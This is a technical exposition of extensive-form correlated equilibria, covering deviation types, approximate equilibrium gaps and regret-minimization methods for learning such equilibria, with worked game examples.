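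A counterfactual deviation cannot use advice that the player reads on the way to the target. In a simplified version of another of their games, Player 1 chooses a goal, "match" or "mismatch", and then both players choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if she achieves it and −1 if not, and Player 2 always gets 0. Half the time, the mediator recommends "mismatch" and tails to Player 1 and heads to Player 2, so she wins. The other half, he recommends "match" and heads to Player 1 and tails to Player 2, so she loses.

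A trigger deviation that switches to tails after "match" makes her win every time. A counterfactual deviation aimed at the same infoset must always choose "match", even when the mediator recommends "mismatch", so she can't infer Player 2's choice from her goal and still averages 0.

Morrill and colleagues originally claimed that ruling out counterfactual deviations also rules out every fixed plan chosen before play. The corrected version of their paper includes a counterexample that MacQueen found in 2022. In it, Player 1 can go left and get 1. If she goes right, she sees Player 2 choose left or right and then moves again. Whatever Player 2 chose, she gets 2 for going right and −2 for going left. The mediator tells her to go left everywhere and tosses a coin for Player 2's move.

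Always going right would give her 2, but her two later infosets lie on different branches. A counterfactual deviation can change her move at only one of them, which gives her (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The corrected paper restores the claim by adding a condition called observable sequential rationality, which also tests the advice from later infosets onward. Here, the advice to go left at her second move fails this condition. Even an NFCE can fail it.

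*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) combines all these types into behavioural deviations. At each infoset the player can follow the advice without looking at it first, choose a move without looking at the advice, or look at it and then choose. She remembers any advice she has looked at or followed.

A player with all these options can do everything that the 2008 definition allows with full strategies, which makes for many cases to check. After ten moves with two actions each, she could remember any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of advice. With reduced strategies there are only 11 cases, because she has either obeyed throughout or first disobeyed at one of the ten moves. The larger set of deviations rules out more distributions over full strategies but no EFCE outcomes, since the mediator can always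 give constant advice at the moves that reduced strategies leave blank.

### Linear correlated equilibrium

A trigger deviation acts on a player's sequence-form vector as a matrix. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, rule out every matrix that turns strategies into strategies. A distribution μ is a linear correlated equilibrium (LCE) if

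Σ μ(π) × [Uᵢ(Mπᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

for every player i and every such matrix M. Since the trigger matrices are among them, every LCE is an EFCE. Every NFCE is an LCE, because a player who knows her whole plan can apply any map to it. Farina and Pipis show that both inclusions can be strict. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) extends the definition to other games with convex strategy sets. If each player makes a single choice from a list, it reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

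It is not obvious what an arbitrary matrix means for a player in a game. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, prove that the linear maps are exactly the deviations available to a player who can question the mediator about her plan under these rules:

1. Her first question is about an infoset where she could make her first move.
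2. Each later question is about an infoset that could come next after the move he has just named.
3. She may ask as many questions as she likes, at any time, and need not be at the infoset she asks about.

In an EFCE, by contrast, she hears only the advice for the infoset she has reached.

The EFCE in the signalling game is no longer an equilibrium if players can ask these questions. A bad student can ask what she would have to send if she were good, and send the same signal. To prevent this, the professor must accept bad students at least as often as good ones. He therefore refuses everyone, as in an NFCE.

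The player can also ask about a later move before making an earlier one. In Myerson's example, Player 1 chooses between staying out for a payoff of 3 and entering a game where a coin toss decides whether she gets 2 or 7. Before choosing, she can ask about her move in the second stage, which reveals the coin toss. She then stays out whenever entering would give her 2, which raises her expected payoff by 1/2 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. The outcome is an EFCE but not an LCE.

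A player can sometimes gain by waiting before she asks for advice. In a game that Zhang and colleagues construct, Player 1 may have to guess one of two secrets, and each secret is in her advice for a different starting infoset. She can ask about only one of these infosets, so she first plays until she knows which secret she needs.

A player who knows her whole plan can deviate in still more ways. Suppose chance sends Player 1 to one of three infosets. Her advice at the first two comes from two independent coin tosses, and the mediator tells Player 2 to play "same" if the tosses agree and "different" if they don't. At the third infoset, Player 1 can bet on Player 2's move, winning or losing 1, but the mediator advises her not to bet. If she knew both tosses, she would win every time. Under the rules above she can ask about only one, and knowing one toss doesn't help her guess whether they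 agree. If nothing else affects the payoffs, this is an LCE but not an NFCE.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) discusses concepts between LCE and NFCE, such as those that rule out all deviations given by low-degree polynomials. Degree two is enough for the bet, because a degree-two map can multiply the entries for the two tosses.

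Farina and Pipis note that linear and behavioural deviations overlap, but neither contains the other. A behavioural deviation never uses advice for an infoset the player has not reached. A linear map works on reduced strategies, so it cannot use advice that applies only after the player has disobeyed.

### Giving the mediator a different role

Forges and Myerson each introduced communication equilibrium in 1986. The players report their private information to the mediator, who bases his advice on the reports. It must be optimal for every player to report honestly and then obey.

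Players can do better if they can report to the mediator. Suppose Player 1 sees a coin toss but has no way to signal the result to Player 2, who has to guess it. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not. In an EFCE, the mediator knows no more about the coin than Player 2 does, so each player's expected payoff is 1/2. In a communication equilibrium, Player 1 reports the result to the mediator, who passes it on to Player 2, and both get 1.

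But players can lie to a mediator who relies on their reports. In the signalling game, a bad student can report that she is good and get the good type's advice, so the professor again refuses everyone. Communication equilibria therefore allow some outcomes that no EFCE allows, and vice versa.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a private version, in which the mediator may not use one player's reports to advise another. It differs from an EFCE only in that players can lie, so it is stricter. A player makes exactly one report at each infoset, and it may be false. She has less freedom than in an LCE, where she can ask several questions at once or save them for later. If no player moves more than once, the timing makes no difference and the two concepts coincide.

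Forges's autonomous device, which takes no reports at all, can hide advice for later stages but not advice meant for a different type. Myerson's example and the signalling game separate these concepts:

| Concept | Can the coin toss stay hidden until Player 1 goes in? | Can the professor accept anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| NFCE | No | No |
| LCE | No | No |
| Communication equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium with an autonomous device | Yes | No |
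| EFCE | Yes | Yes |

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, argue that there is no clear correct way to extend Aumann's definition beyond normal-form games. They note that Forges listed five legitimate definitions in 1993, and they add another for two players who have no mediator and reach an equilibrium through repeated play. In their profile correlated equilibrium, each player can explain the joint behaviour by imagining a mediator who would produce it and whose advice she would want to follow. The two players may imagine different mediators. When each player makes only one choice, a single mediator can always serve both, but in a game tree there may be no mediator who would produce the same behaviour and whose advice both would follow.

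## What an approximate equilibrium means

Algorithms that learn an EFCE run for a finite number of rounds, and when they stop, some player can usually still gain a little by disobeying. The EFCE gap measures how much. It is the largest trigger gain over all players, triggers (I, a) and continuation strategies τ, and it counts as zero if no trigger gain is positive:

EFCE gap of μ = max { 0, largest trigger gain of any (I, a) with any τ }

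A distribution μ is an ε-EFCE if its gap is at most ε, so a 0-EFCE is an exact EFCE. Farina and colleagues use this definition, as does *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*.

The number ε limits the payoff a player can gain, on average over the whole game, by disobeying at one trigger. It does not limit what she can gain by disobeying wherever doing so raises her payoff, or her gain measured at the moment she reads a bad recommendation. All three limits are zero in an exact EFCE, but they can differ when ε is positive.

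### Three measures in the signalling game

Suppose the mediator in the signalling game tells the bad student the accepted signal with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. More of the students who send that signal are now bad, and the professor would rather refuse them. When he sees X and reads "accept", the sums are:

| Student | Probability | Payoff from accepting × probability | Payoff from refusing × probability |
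|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 | 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 |
| Bad | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 | 0 | 6 × 3/16 = 1.125 |
| **Total** | **7/16** | **2.5** | **2.625** |

Refusing gains 1/8, and the same holds at Y. No other trigger has a positive gain. A good student loses 1 by switching signals, a bad student loses 0.75, and the professor loses 0.375 by accepting when he reads "refuse". The EFCE gap is therefore 1/8.

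The extended game also allows the professor to refuse at both signals, which is not a single trigger deviation. Obeying gives him 5.75 and refusing at both signals gives him 6, so his whole-strategy gain, the most he can gain by any deviation, is 1/4.

Once he has read "accept" at X, he can ignore the 9/16 of cases in which something else happens. His conditional gain is the trigger gain divided by the probability of the trigger, (1/8)/(7/16) = 2/7. He now expects 40/7, or about 5.71, from accepting and 6 from refusing.

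| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest trigger gain (the EFCE gap) | 2.625 − 2.5 | 1/8 |
| Whole-strategy gain | 1/8 + 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Largest conditional gain | (1/8) ÷ (7/16) | 2/7 |

### How far apart the measures can be

For any one player,

largest trigger gain ≤ whole-strategy gain ≤ largest trigger gain × number of her triggers,

where a largest trigger gain below zero again counts as zero. The first inequality holds because a trigger deviation is one of the deviations that the extended game allows. The second follows from the split by first disobedience: the gain of any rule is a sum of trigger gains, with at most one term for each trigger, and no term can exceed the largest. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, prove both inequalities, taking the number of infosets times the number of actions as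 the number of triggers. The professor has four triggers, so his whole-strategy gain has to lie between 1/8 and 1/2.

Song and colleagues remark that the extra factor is inherent, not an artefact of the proof. A guessing game shows how large it can be. Chance deals Player 1 one of 20 cards, which have no effect on the payoffs. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails and always gets 0. Player 1 then guesses his choice, and gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. The mediator tosses a coin to decide which side to recommend to Player 2, and sets Player 1's advice for every card to the opposite side.

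Player 1 is always wrong if she obeys and always right if she does the opposite, so her whole-strategy gain is 1, the entire range of her payoffs. But she has 40 triggers, each with probability 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40, and disobeying at one of them gains only 1/40, so the distribution is a 0.025-EFCE.

In games with several moves, the factor can be smaller than the number of triggers, because a player cannot disobey for the first time at two triggers along the same sequence. Player 1 in the example tree has eight triggers, but under any single rule she can first disobey at no more than six of them, two each at B, C and D.

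The whole-strategy gain also cannot exceed the largest conditional gain. The triggers at which a rule first disobeys never occur in the same run, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The rule's gain is the sum of its conditional gains weighted by these probabilities, so it is no larger than the largest of those gains. In the guessing game, the whole-strategy gain and the largest conditional gain are both 1.

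The inclusions between equilibrium concepts also weaken when ε is positive. Every exact EFCE is an NFCCE, but the distribution in the signalling game is a 1/8-EFCE and only a 1/4-NFCCE, because the professor can gain 1/4 by deciding to refuse everyone before he reads any advice. The inclusion of EFCEs in the EFCCEs weakens similarly. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, define an ε-EFCCE by the largest gain from declining the advice at one infoset. That gain is the sum of the trigger gains at the infoset, so an ε-EFCE only guarantees that it is at most 3ε where there are three actions.

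### K-EFCE: counting acts of disobedience

Song and colleagues define a series of concepts, K-EFCE, in which a player may read each recommendation and disobey up to K times. After the K-th disobedience she gets no more advice and has to choose her own moves. Their main measure is the K-EFCE gap, the most that any player can gain in this way, rather than the largest trigger gain.

| K | When the advice stops | Corresponding concept |
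|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before the first move | NFCCE |
| 1 | After the first disobedience | EFCE |
| 2 | After the second disobedience | Stricter than EFCE |
| ∞ | Never | Equilibrium against behavioural deviations |

The 1-EFCE gap is the largest whole-strategy gain of any player. An exact 1-EFCE is therefore the same as an exact EFCE, but the approximate versions differ. For example, the distribution in the guessing game has an EFCE gap of 0.025 but a 1-EFCE gap of 1.

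The gap never shrinks as K grows, because a player who may disobey more often can always choose not to, but it can jump. In the game with the upgraded seats, the 1-EFCE gap is 0 and the 2-EFCE gap is 1, because a Player 1 who may disobey twice still hears which event to choose after upgrading. For every K, Song and colleagues construct a game with K + 1 moves and a distribution whose K-EFCE gap is 0 and whose (K + 1)-EFCE gap is at least 1/3. So no multiple of the K-EFCE gap is an upper bound on the (K + 1)-EFCE gap in general.

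These differences concern distributions over full strategies. If the mediator gives constant advice wherever a reduced strategy specifies no action, the gap is the same for every K ≥ 1.

### What the weighting hides

Suppose a recommendation occurs with probability 0.001, and the player who receives it would gain 10 by disobeying. Its trigger gain is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, the same as for a recommendation that occurs in every run and that the player would gain 0.01 by disobeying. A player who receives the first recommendation has a strong reason to disobey, because she would still gain 10 however unlikely it was that she would receive it.

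In general, an ε-EFCE guarantees a conditional gain of at most ε/p at a trigger of probability p. With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.023 for the professor's "accept" at X, which has probability 7/16, and 10 for the rare recommendation. A stricter definition could require

Dev − Obey ≤ ε × probability of the trigger

for every trigger and continuation. This limits the conditional gain to ε. It is no harder to write down, since the probability of a trigger is also linear in μ. The usual definition follows instead from treating obedience as an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which players compare expected payoffs before the game starts.

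Neither version catches advice that nobody reads. In an entry game, an entrant decides whether to enter a market, and if she does, the incumbent decides whether to fight her or accommodate her:

| What happens | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

The mediator always recommends "stay out" to the entrant and "fight" to the incumbent. As with the earlier threat to choose (0, 0), this is an exact EFCE, even though the incumbent would lose 3 by fighting.

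Now suppose the mediator recommends entry with a small probability t and still advises the incumbent to fight. The incumbent's trigger gain is 3t, which goes to zero as t does. His conditional gain is 3 for every positive t and undefined (0/0) at t = 0. Raising K does not help either, because the incumbent never moves when t = 0, so allowing him more disobedient moves cannot change his payoff.

### Refinements with trembling hands

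Marchesi and Gatti define a stricter equilibrium, the extensive-form perfect correlated equilibrium (EFPCE), in which players take every action with some small minimum probability. It excludes the incumbent's threat and builds on Reinhard Selten's 1975 idea of the trembling hand. The perturbed game is the extended game with these minimums, which apply to the players but not to the mediator. A player obeys in this game by giving the recommended action all the probability that the minimums leave over.

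In the entry game, suppose every action must be played with probability at least η. An entrant who hears "stay out" then enters with probability η, and an incumbent who hears "fight" fights with probability 1 − η. If the incumbent accommodates as often as the rules allow, the probability of accommodation after entry rises from η to 1 − η, which raises his expected payoff by 3η(1 − 2η). This gain is positive for every η below 1/2, so the threat to fight is not credible. The mediator has to recommend "accommodate", and then the entrant wants to enter. The only EFPCE recommends entering and accommodating.

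The definition needs full strategies, since a mistake can take a player to an infoset where her reduced strategy specifies no action. Mistakes can bring play to I even when the earlier advice would have led away from it, so the trigger sum must include those cases. The deviating player also makes mistakes while she follows her continuation.

In an example from Marchesi and Gatti, Player 1 can guarantee herself 1 with her first move a, whereas b gives her at most 1/2. In every EFCE the mediator recommends a, and can then recommend anything after b. In an EFPCE the mediator must recommend good moves after b too. For instance, Player 2 has one move there that always gives him 1 and another that always gives him 0, and the mediator must recommend the first.

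Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defined a perfect correlated equilibrium for normal-form games in 1996. Marchesi and Gatti note that applying this definition to the normal form of an extensive-form game does not generally remove bad advice at unreached information sets. To remove it, the model must have players make mistakes separately at each information set.

A distribution either is or is not an EFPCE, and defining a useful approximate version takes some care. For a fixed η, the ordinary gap of the perturbed game in the entry game is 3η(1 − 2η), or just under 0.003 when η = 0.001. Judged by this gap, the threat would seem nearly harmless. The problem is visible in the conditional gain, which is the gap divided by the probability η that the incumbent has to move, and is almost 3.

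### Computing the gap

The gap is the largest trigger gain, or zero if none is positive. Computing it requires one backward pass for each trigger to find the best continuation.

In the example tree, suppose the mediator always gives Player 1 the plan 2-8, which pays her 4. Player 2's plan says left at R with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and Player 2 gets 0 at every leaf. Player 1's other payoffs are 5 after action 3, 2 after action 4, 1 after action 5, 3 after action 6 and 0 after action 7. For the trigger (A, 2), the pass runs:

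| Infoset | Weighted value of each option | Best option | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3: 5 × 0.6 = 3; 4: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5: 1 × 0.4 = 0.4; 6: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| D | 7: 0; 8: 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A | 1: 3 + 1.2 = 4.2; 2: 4 | 1 | 4.2 |

At (A, 2), obeying gives 4, and the best continuation, 1-3-6, has a trigger gain of 0.2. At (D, 8), the only deviation loses 4. Player 1's other triggers never occur, and Player 2 cannot gain, so the EFCE gap is 0.2. The conditional gain is also 0.2 because (A, 2) occurs in every run.

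A second pass turns the trigger gains into the whole-strategy gain. Write g(I, a) for the largest trigger gain at (I, a). Starting from the last triggers on each path, compute

W(I, a) = max { 0, g(I, a), Σ W(J, b) },

where the sum runs over the triggers (J, b) that could come next if the player obeys at (I, a). She either disobeys now and collects g(I, a), or obeys and keeps the chance to disobey later. Adding W over the triggers at her first infosets gives her whole-strategy gain. In the guessing game, this adds 1/40 forty times.

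The same recursion can be turned into a linear program that searches for a distribution over a given list of strategy profiles that has a small gap. The probabilities of the profiles become variables, and each maximum in the backward pass becomes a set of inequalities requiring the value of an infoset to be at least the value of each option there. Further inequalities require every trigger gain to be at most t, which the program minimises. Cheval and colleagues solve a program of this kind for the NFCE, which needs a backward pass for each whole plan that the mediator might recommend, instead of one for each trigger.

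### Units and totals

Multiplying all payoffs by 10 multiplies every gap by 10, while adding a constant to a player's payoffs changes nothing. A gap therefore means little without the range of the payoffs, and the conventions vary:

- Farina and colleagues allow any real payoffs and limit the gain at a single trigger.
- Anagnostides and colleagues limit the same gain, with payoffs between −1 and 1.
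- *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* also limits the gain at a single trigger, with payoffs between 0 and 1.
- Song and colleagues let players earn between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, so the total can be as large as H. At K = 1, they limit the whole-strategy gain.
- Cheval and colleagues scale payoffs to between 0 and 1. Their approximate NFCE limits the gain from replacing one recommended plan by another, weighted by the probability of the recommended plan.

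The professor's gain of 1/8 in a game with payoffs from 0 to 10 becomes 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rescaling each player's payoffs separately leaves the set of exact equilibria unchanged, but it can change which player determines the gap.

These definitions all take each player's largest gain from deviating and use the maximum over the players. One could instead add up these gains. With n players, the sum lies between the maximum and n times the maximum. Here too, one measure is zero exactly when the other is, but a target of 0.01 is stricter for the sum.

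### Estimating the gap from samples

If there are too many strategy profiles to list, one can sample profiles from μ and compute the gap of the sample. The result tends to be too high because it is the largest of several noisy estimates. Each estimated gain is right on average, but the largest tends to be one that came out too high by chance.

In the original signalling equilibrium, for example, the bad student gains exactly zero by switching signals after either recommendation, so the true gap is zero. In a sample of 1,000 profiles, each of these two gains varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the sample's gap is about 0.05 on average. Choosing the best deviation on one half of the sample and measuring its gain on the other half removes this bias for the chosen deviation, although another deviation may have a larger true gain. The problem does not arise if μ is defined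 as the record of past play, because one can then compute its gap exactly.

A different error arises when the mediator does not know the players' payoffs. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, the mediator learns them from how players respond to payments. The quantities he estimates are conditional differences. Fix one strategy profile and one infoset I that play reaches with probability ρ under it. Let v(b) be the player's expected payoff, given that play has reached I, if she plays b there and everyone otherwise follows the profile. If the profile prescribes a, switching to b changes her payoff over the whole game by

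ρ × [v(b) − v(a)].

In the signalling game, suppose both types of student hear X and the professor accepts X. A bad student gets 6 from X and 0 from Y, so the conditional difference is −6. The student is bad with probability 1/2, so switching to Y when bad changes her expected payoff by −3. This differs from the earlier conditional gain, which averages over all the profiles the mediator could have drawn, because a bad student who hears X doesn't know which one it was.

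The payoff difference between any two plans is the sum of the differences from changing the move at one infoset at a time, and every trigger gain is an average of such payoff differences over μ. If each conditional value is correct to within r, apart from a constant that cancels out, the difference at each infoset is correct to within 2r. The error in the gap is then at most 2r times the largest number of infosets that any player has. For example, if that number is ten, r = 0.001 and the estimated gap is 0.03, the true gap is at most 0.05.

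This procedure needs a number of rounds that grows with 1/ρ², so an infoset that play reaches a tenth as often can take a hundred times as many rounds. The paper also proves that every procedure needs at least on the order of 1/ρ rounds. Much of this work goes into infosets that matter little for the gap, because an error in a conditional difference is multiplied by ρ before it enters the gap. The extra accuracy is still necessary if the conditional gains themselves are of interest.

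### Closeness to an exact equilibrium

An approximate EFCE with a small gap can be far from every exact EFCE. Suppose Player 1 chooses between left, which gives her 1, and right, which gives her 0.99. Player 2 has no move and gets 0 after left and 100 after right. Always recommending right is a 0.01-EFCE. The only exact EFCE always recommends left, so the two distributions have no outcome in common.

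In any given game, the distance to the nearest exact EFCE is at most a constant times the gap. This follows from Alan Hoffman's 1952 theorem on systems of linear inequalities. The constant depends on the game, and it is 100 in the game just described if distance means the amount of probability that has to move. In the signalling game, the advice for the two types differs with probability 1/4 when the gap is 1/8, and raising that probability to 1/3 gives an exact EFCE.

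Cheval and colleagues work out how small a gap has to be before it guarantees an exact equilibrium on the same profiles. Their result is for the NFCE. If a distribution uses at most K profiles and its gap is no more than

1 / (2 × ((K + 1) × B)^(K+1)),

then changing the probabilities of those profiles, without adding new ones, can produce an exact NFCE. Here B is the product of the denominators of all the payoffs and chance probabilities in the tree, and K is a number that they compute from the players' infosets and actions. In the signalling game, K is 13 and B is 1,562,500, which gives a threshold of about 10⁻¹⁰³. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a much larger gap may be small enough in practice. But ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so a numerical solver cannot use this theorem to certify that an exact equilibrium exists on the profiles it has found.

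### Closeness to the best value

The gap also doesn't measure how good an equilibrium is. If the professor refuses everyone, the gap is zero and the payoffs add up to 6, although other exact EFCEs reach a total of 10.

An ε-EFCE can also give higher payoffs than any exact EFCE, because it may violate the incentive conditions by up to ε. In the version with a gap of 1/8, the student gets 5 − 3 × 1/4 = 4.25, while no exact EFCE gives her more than 4. In the game with left and right, allowing a gap of 0.01 raises the sum of payoffs from 1 to 100.99. Comparing the values of two approximate equilibria is therefore fair only if their gaps are similar. Showing that an approximate EFCE is close to optimal requires a bound on its gap and a separate comparison of its value with that of the best exact EFCE.

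## Learning an approximate equilibrium through trigger regret

Players can reach an approximate EFCE without a mediator and without knowing one another's payoffs. They play the same game many times, and each adjusts her strategy so that, looking back, no single trigger deviation would have earned her much more. The record of their joint play then has a small EFCE gap. Game theorists have known for more than 20 years that this works for Aumann's correlated equilibrium in games with a single move. Celli and colleagues gave the first such procedure for the EFCE, and Farina and colleagues later gave one with an explicit bound on the gap.

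### Regret against a set of deviations

Suppose the players play a game T times. In round t, player i uses the strategy xᵗ. Write uᵗ(x) for the expected payoff that a strategy x would have given her in that round, with the other players' strategies as they were. Let Φ be a set of maps that turn strategies into strategies. Her regret against Φ is

R = max over φ in Φ of Σ [uᵗ(φ(xᵗ)) − uᵗ(xᵗ)],

where the sum runs over all T rounds. It measures how much more she would have earned in total by applying the best single map to everything she played.

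If Φ contains only constant maps, each of which replaces every strategy with one fixed plan, R is called external regret, and keeping it low leads to an NFCCE. If Φ contains the trigger maps, R is the trigger regret, and keeping it low leads to an EFCE.

Four rounds of Chicken illustrate how to compute a player's trigger regret. The only trigger deviations that change her play are driving on whenever she would have swerved and swerving whenever she would have driven on.

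| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Player 1's gain from the opposite move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swerves | drives on | 2, 7 | −2 |
| 2 | drives on | swerves | 7, 2 | −1 |
| 3 | swerves | swerves | 6, 6 | 1 |
| 4 | swerves | swerves | 6, 6 | 1 |

Player 1 swerved in rounds 1, 3 and 4. Driving on in all three would have changed her total payoff by −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, and swerving in round 2 would have lowered it by 1. Her trigger regret is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is Player 2's.

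### From regret to equilibrium

If each player's trigger regret after T rounds is at most R, the average of their joint play is an (R/T)-EFCE. The proof only regroups a sum. Let πᵗ be the profile of plans that the players used in round t, and let μ(π) be the fraction of rounds in which they used the profile π. For every player i and every trigger matrix M, low regret means

Σ [Uᵢ(Mπᵢᵗ, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵗ)] ≤ R, summed over the rounds t.

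The bracket depends only on which profile the players used, not on when they used it. Collecting the rounds with the same profile and dividing by T gives

Σ μ(π) × [Uᵢ(Mπᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)] ≤ R/T, summed over the profiles π.

The left side is the trigger gain under μ, so no trigger gain exceeds R/T. The proof doesn't depend on how the players chose their plans.

A mediator can use such a record by picking one of the T past rounds at random and sealing the plans from that round in envelopes. He needs to store only T profiles, however many the game has.

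The guarantee covers the average of joint play and nothing else. In the four rounds of Chicken, the record puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each outcome in which one of them drives on. This is an exact EFCE. Two other ways of summarising the same rounds fail:

| What the mediator draws from | EFCE gap |
|---|---|
| The record of joint play | 0 |
| The last round only | 1 |
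| Each driver's average, drawn independently | 3/16 |

In the last round both drivers swerve, so either would gain 1 by driving on. Averaged over the rounds, each driver swerves 3/4 of the time. Against an opponent who does so independently, driving on earns 7 × 3/4 = 5.25 and swerving earns 6 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5. A driver who always drives on gains this extra 0.25 in the 3/4 of cases where they would have swerved, for an expected gain of 3/16. Drawing each driver's move independently from their average loses the correlation that arises because the drivers played different pairs of moves in different rounds.

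### Playing a strategy that the map leaves unchanged

Trigger regret is harder to control than external regret because a trigger deviation modifies whatever the player did. When she changes her strategy, the alternatives change too. Gordon and colleagues found a general way around this, which Farina and colleagues apply to trigger maps. It starts from a regret minimiser, any method whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and uses it to choose maps instead of strategies. Each round has three steps:

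1. The regret minimiser chooses a map φᵗ, which can be a weighted average of trigger maps.
2. The player finds a strategy xᵗ that this map leaves unchanged, so φᵗ(xᵗ) = xᵗ, and plays it.
3. She scores every map φ by the payoff uᵗ(φ(xᵗ)) it would have given her, and the regret minimiser updates on these scores.

The regret minimiser keeps the sum over t of uᵗ(φ(xᵗ)) − uᵗ(φᵗ(xᵗ)) small for every trigger map φ. Since φᵗ(xᵗ) = xᵗ, the largest of these sums is the player's trigger regret.

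The method can be followed by hand in Chicken, with two maps: "drive on instead of swerving" and "swerve instead of driving on". A simple regret minimiser called regret matching gives each map a weight in proportion to its total gain so far, counting negative totals as zero. The averaged map leaves a strategy unchanged if it moves as much probability from swerving to driving on as it moves back:

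weight of the first map × probability of swerving = weight of the second map × probability of driving on.

Suppose both drivers start with equal weights and score the maps against each other's mixed strategies. They then make the same changes in every round:

| Round | Weights of the two maps | Probability of swerving | Gains in this round | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
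| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.31, 0.94 | 0.44, 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.14, −0.05 | 0.58, 1.14 |

From round 5 on, the probability of swerving stays within 0.005 of 2/3, its value in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The totals then hardly change, so the record's gap falls roughly as 1.14/T, to about 0.011 after 100 rounds. The record in this run consists of the mixed strategies, and the proof works the same way for them.

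### Finding the strategy in a tree

A tree usually has too many trigger maps to score one by one, so Farina and colleagues build the regret minimiser out of smaller ones. Each trigger has its own minimiser, which chooses a continuation strategy. This minimiser can use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs a small regret minimiser at every infoset. Another minimiser distributes weight over the triggers, for example by regret matching. The overall regret is at most the regret of the minimiser that sets the weights plus the largest regret of any continuation minimiser.

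The remaining task is to find a strategy that the averaged map leaves unchanged. In the example tree, suppose the map for Player 1 combines three trigger deviations:

- weight 1/2 on the trigger (A, 1) with continuation 2-7
- weight 1/3 on the trigger (A, 2) with continuation 1-3-5
- weight 1/6 on the trigger (B, 3) with continuation 4

For each action, the probability that the map removes must equal the probability that it adds. Player 1 can solve these conditions from the top of the tree down:

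| Infoset | Probability removed = probability added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | action 1: 1/2 × q(1) = 1/3 × q(2) | q(1) = 0.4, q(2) = 0.6 |
| B | action 3: 2/3 × q(3) = 1/3 × q(2) | q(3) = 0.3 |
| B | action 4: 1/2 × q(4) = 1/6 × q(3) | q(4) = 0.1 |
| C | action 5: 1/2 × q(5) = 1/3 × q(2) | q(5) = 0.4 |
| C | action 6: 1/2 × q(6) = 0 | q(6) = 0 |
| D | action 7: 1/3 × q(7) = 1/2 × q(1) | q(7) = 0.6 |
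| D | action 8: 1/3 × q(8) = 0 | q(8) = 0 |

At A, the first deviation turns action 1 into action 2 with weight 1/2, and the second turns action 2 into action 1 with weight 1/3. The flows balance at 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. At B, the first and third deviations remove action 3, with a total weight of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The first removes it because Player 1 no longer opens with action 1, and the third because she plays action 4 instead. The second deviation adds action 3 whenever she would have opened with action 2.

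Player 1 can work downwards because the probability that arrives at an infoset from triggers higher up depends only on entries the player has already found. At each infoset, the player then needs the stationary distribution of a small Markov chain, a random process that jumps between the actions there. The stationary distribution is the set of probabilities that stay the same after a jump. Finding it takes one line of algebra with two actions and requires solving a system of linear equations with more. The rest of the work in a round grows with the square of the player's number of sequences.

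### The guarantee and its probability

In the full algorithm, each player draws a pure plan from her mixed strategy in every round and plays it. She then needs full feedback, meaning that she can work out what every other strategy would have earned her against the plans that the others drew. After T rounds, Farina and colleagues bound the EFCE gap of the record by

D × [2N + √(8 ln(n/δ))] / √T, with probability at least 1 − δ.

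D is the range of the payoffs, N the number of nodes in the tree and n the number of players. The term 2N comes from the regret minimisers' bound, which holds with certainty whatever the other players do. "With high probability" is needed only because the pure plans drawn could be worse than the mixed strategies they come from. Chance moves add no uncertainty, since uᵗ averages over them. As T goes to infinity, the gap goes to zero with probability 1.

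The proof of the sampling term has a weak point because it bounds the effect of the draws for a deviation chosen in advance, then applies that bound to the best deviation, which depends on the draws. Replacing n/δ with the number of possible deviations divided by δ fixes this. In the Indian poker game, which has 10⁷⁰ deviations, this raises the square root from about 7 to about 36 at δ = 0.01. Since 2N is more than 2,600 in that game, the correction makes little difference, and the gap still shrinks as 1/√T.

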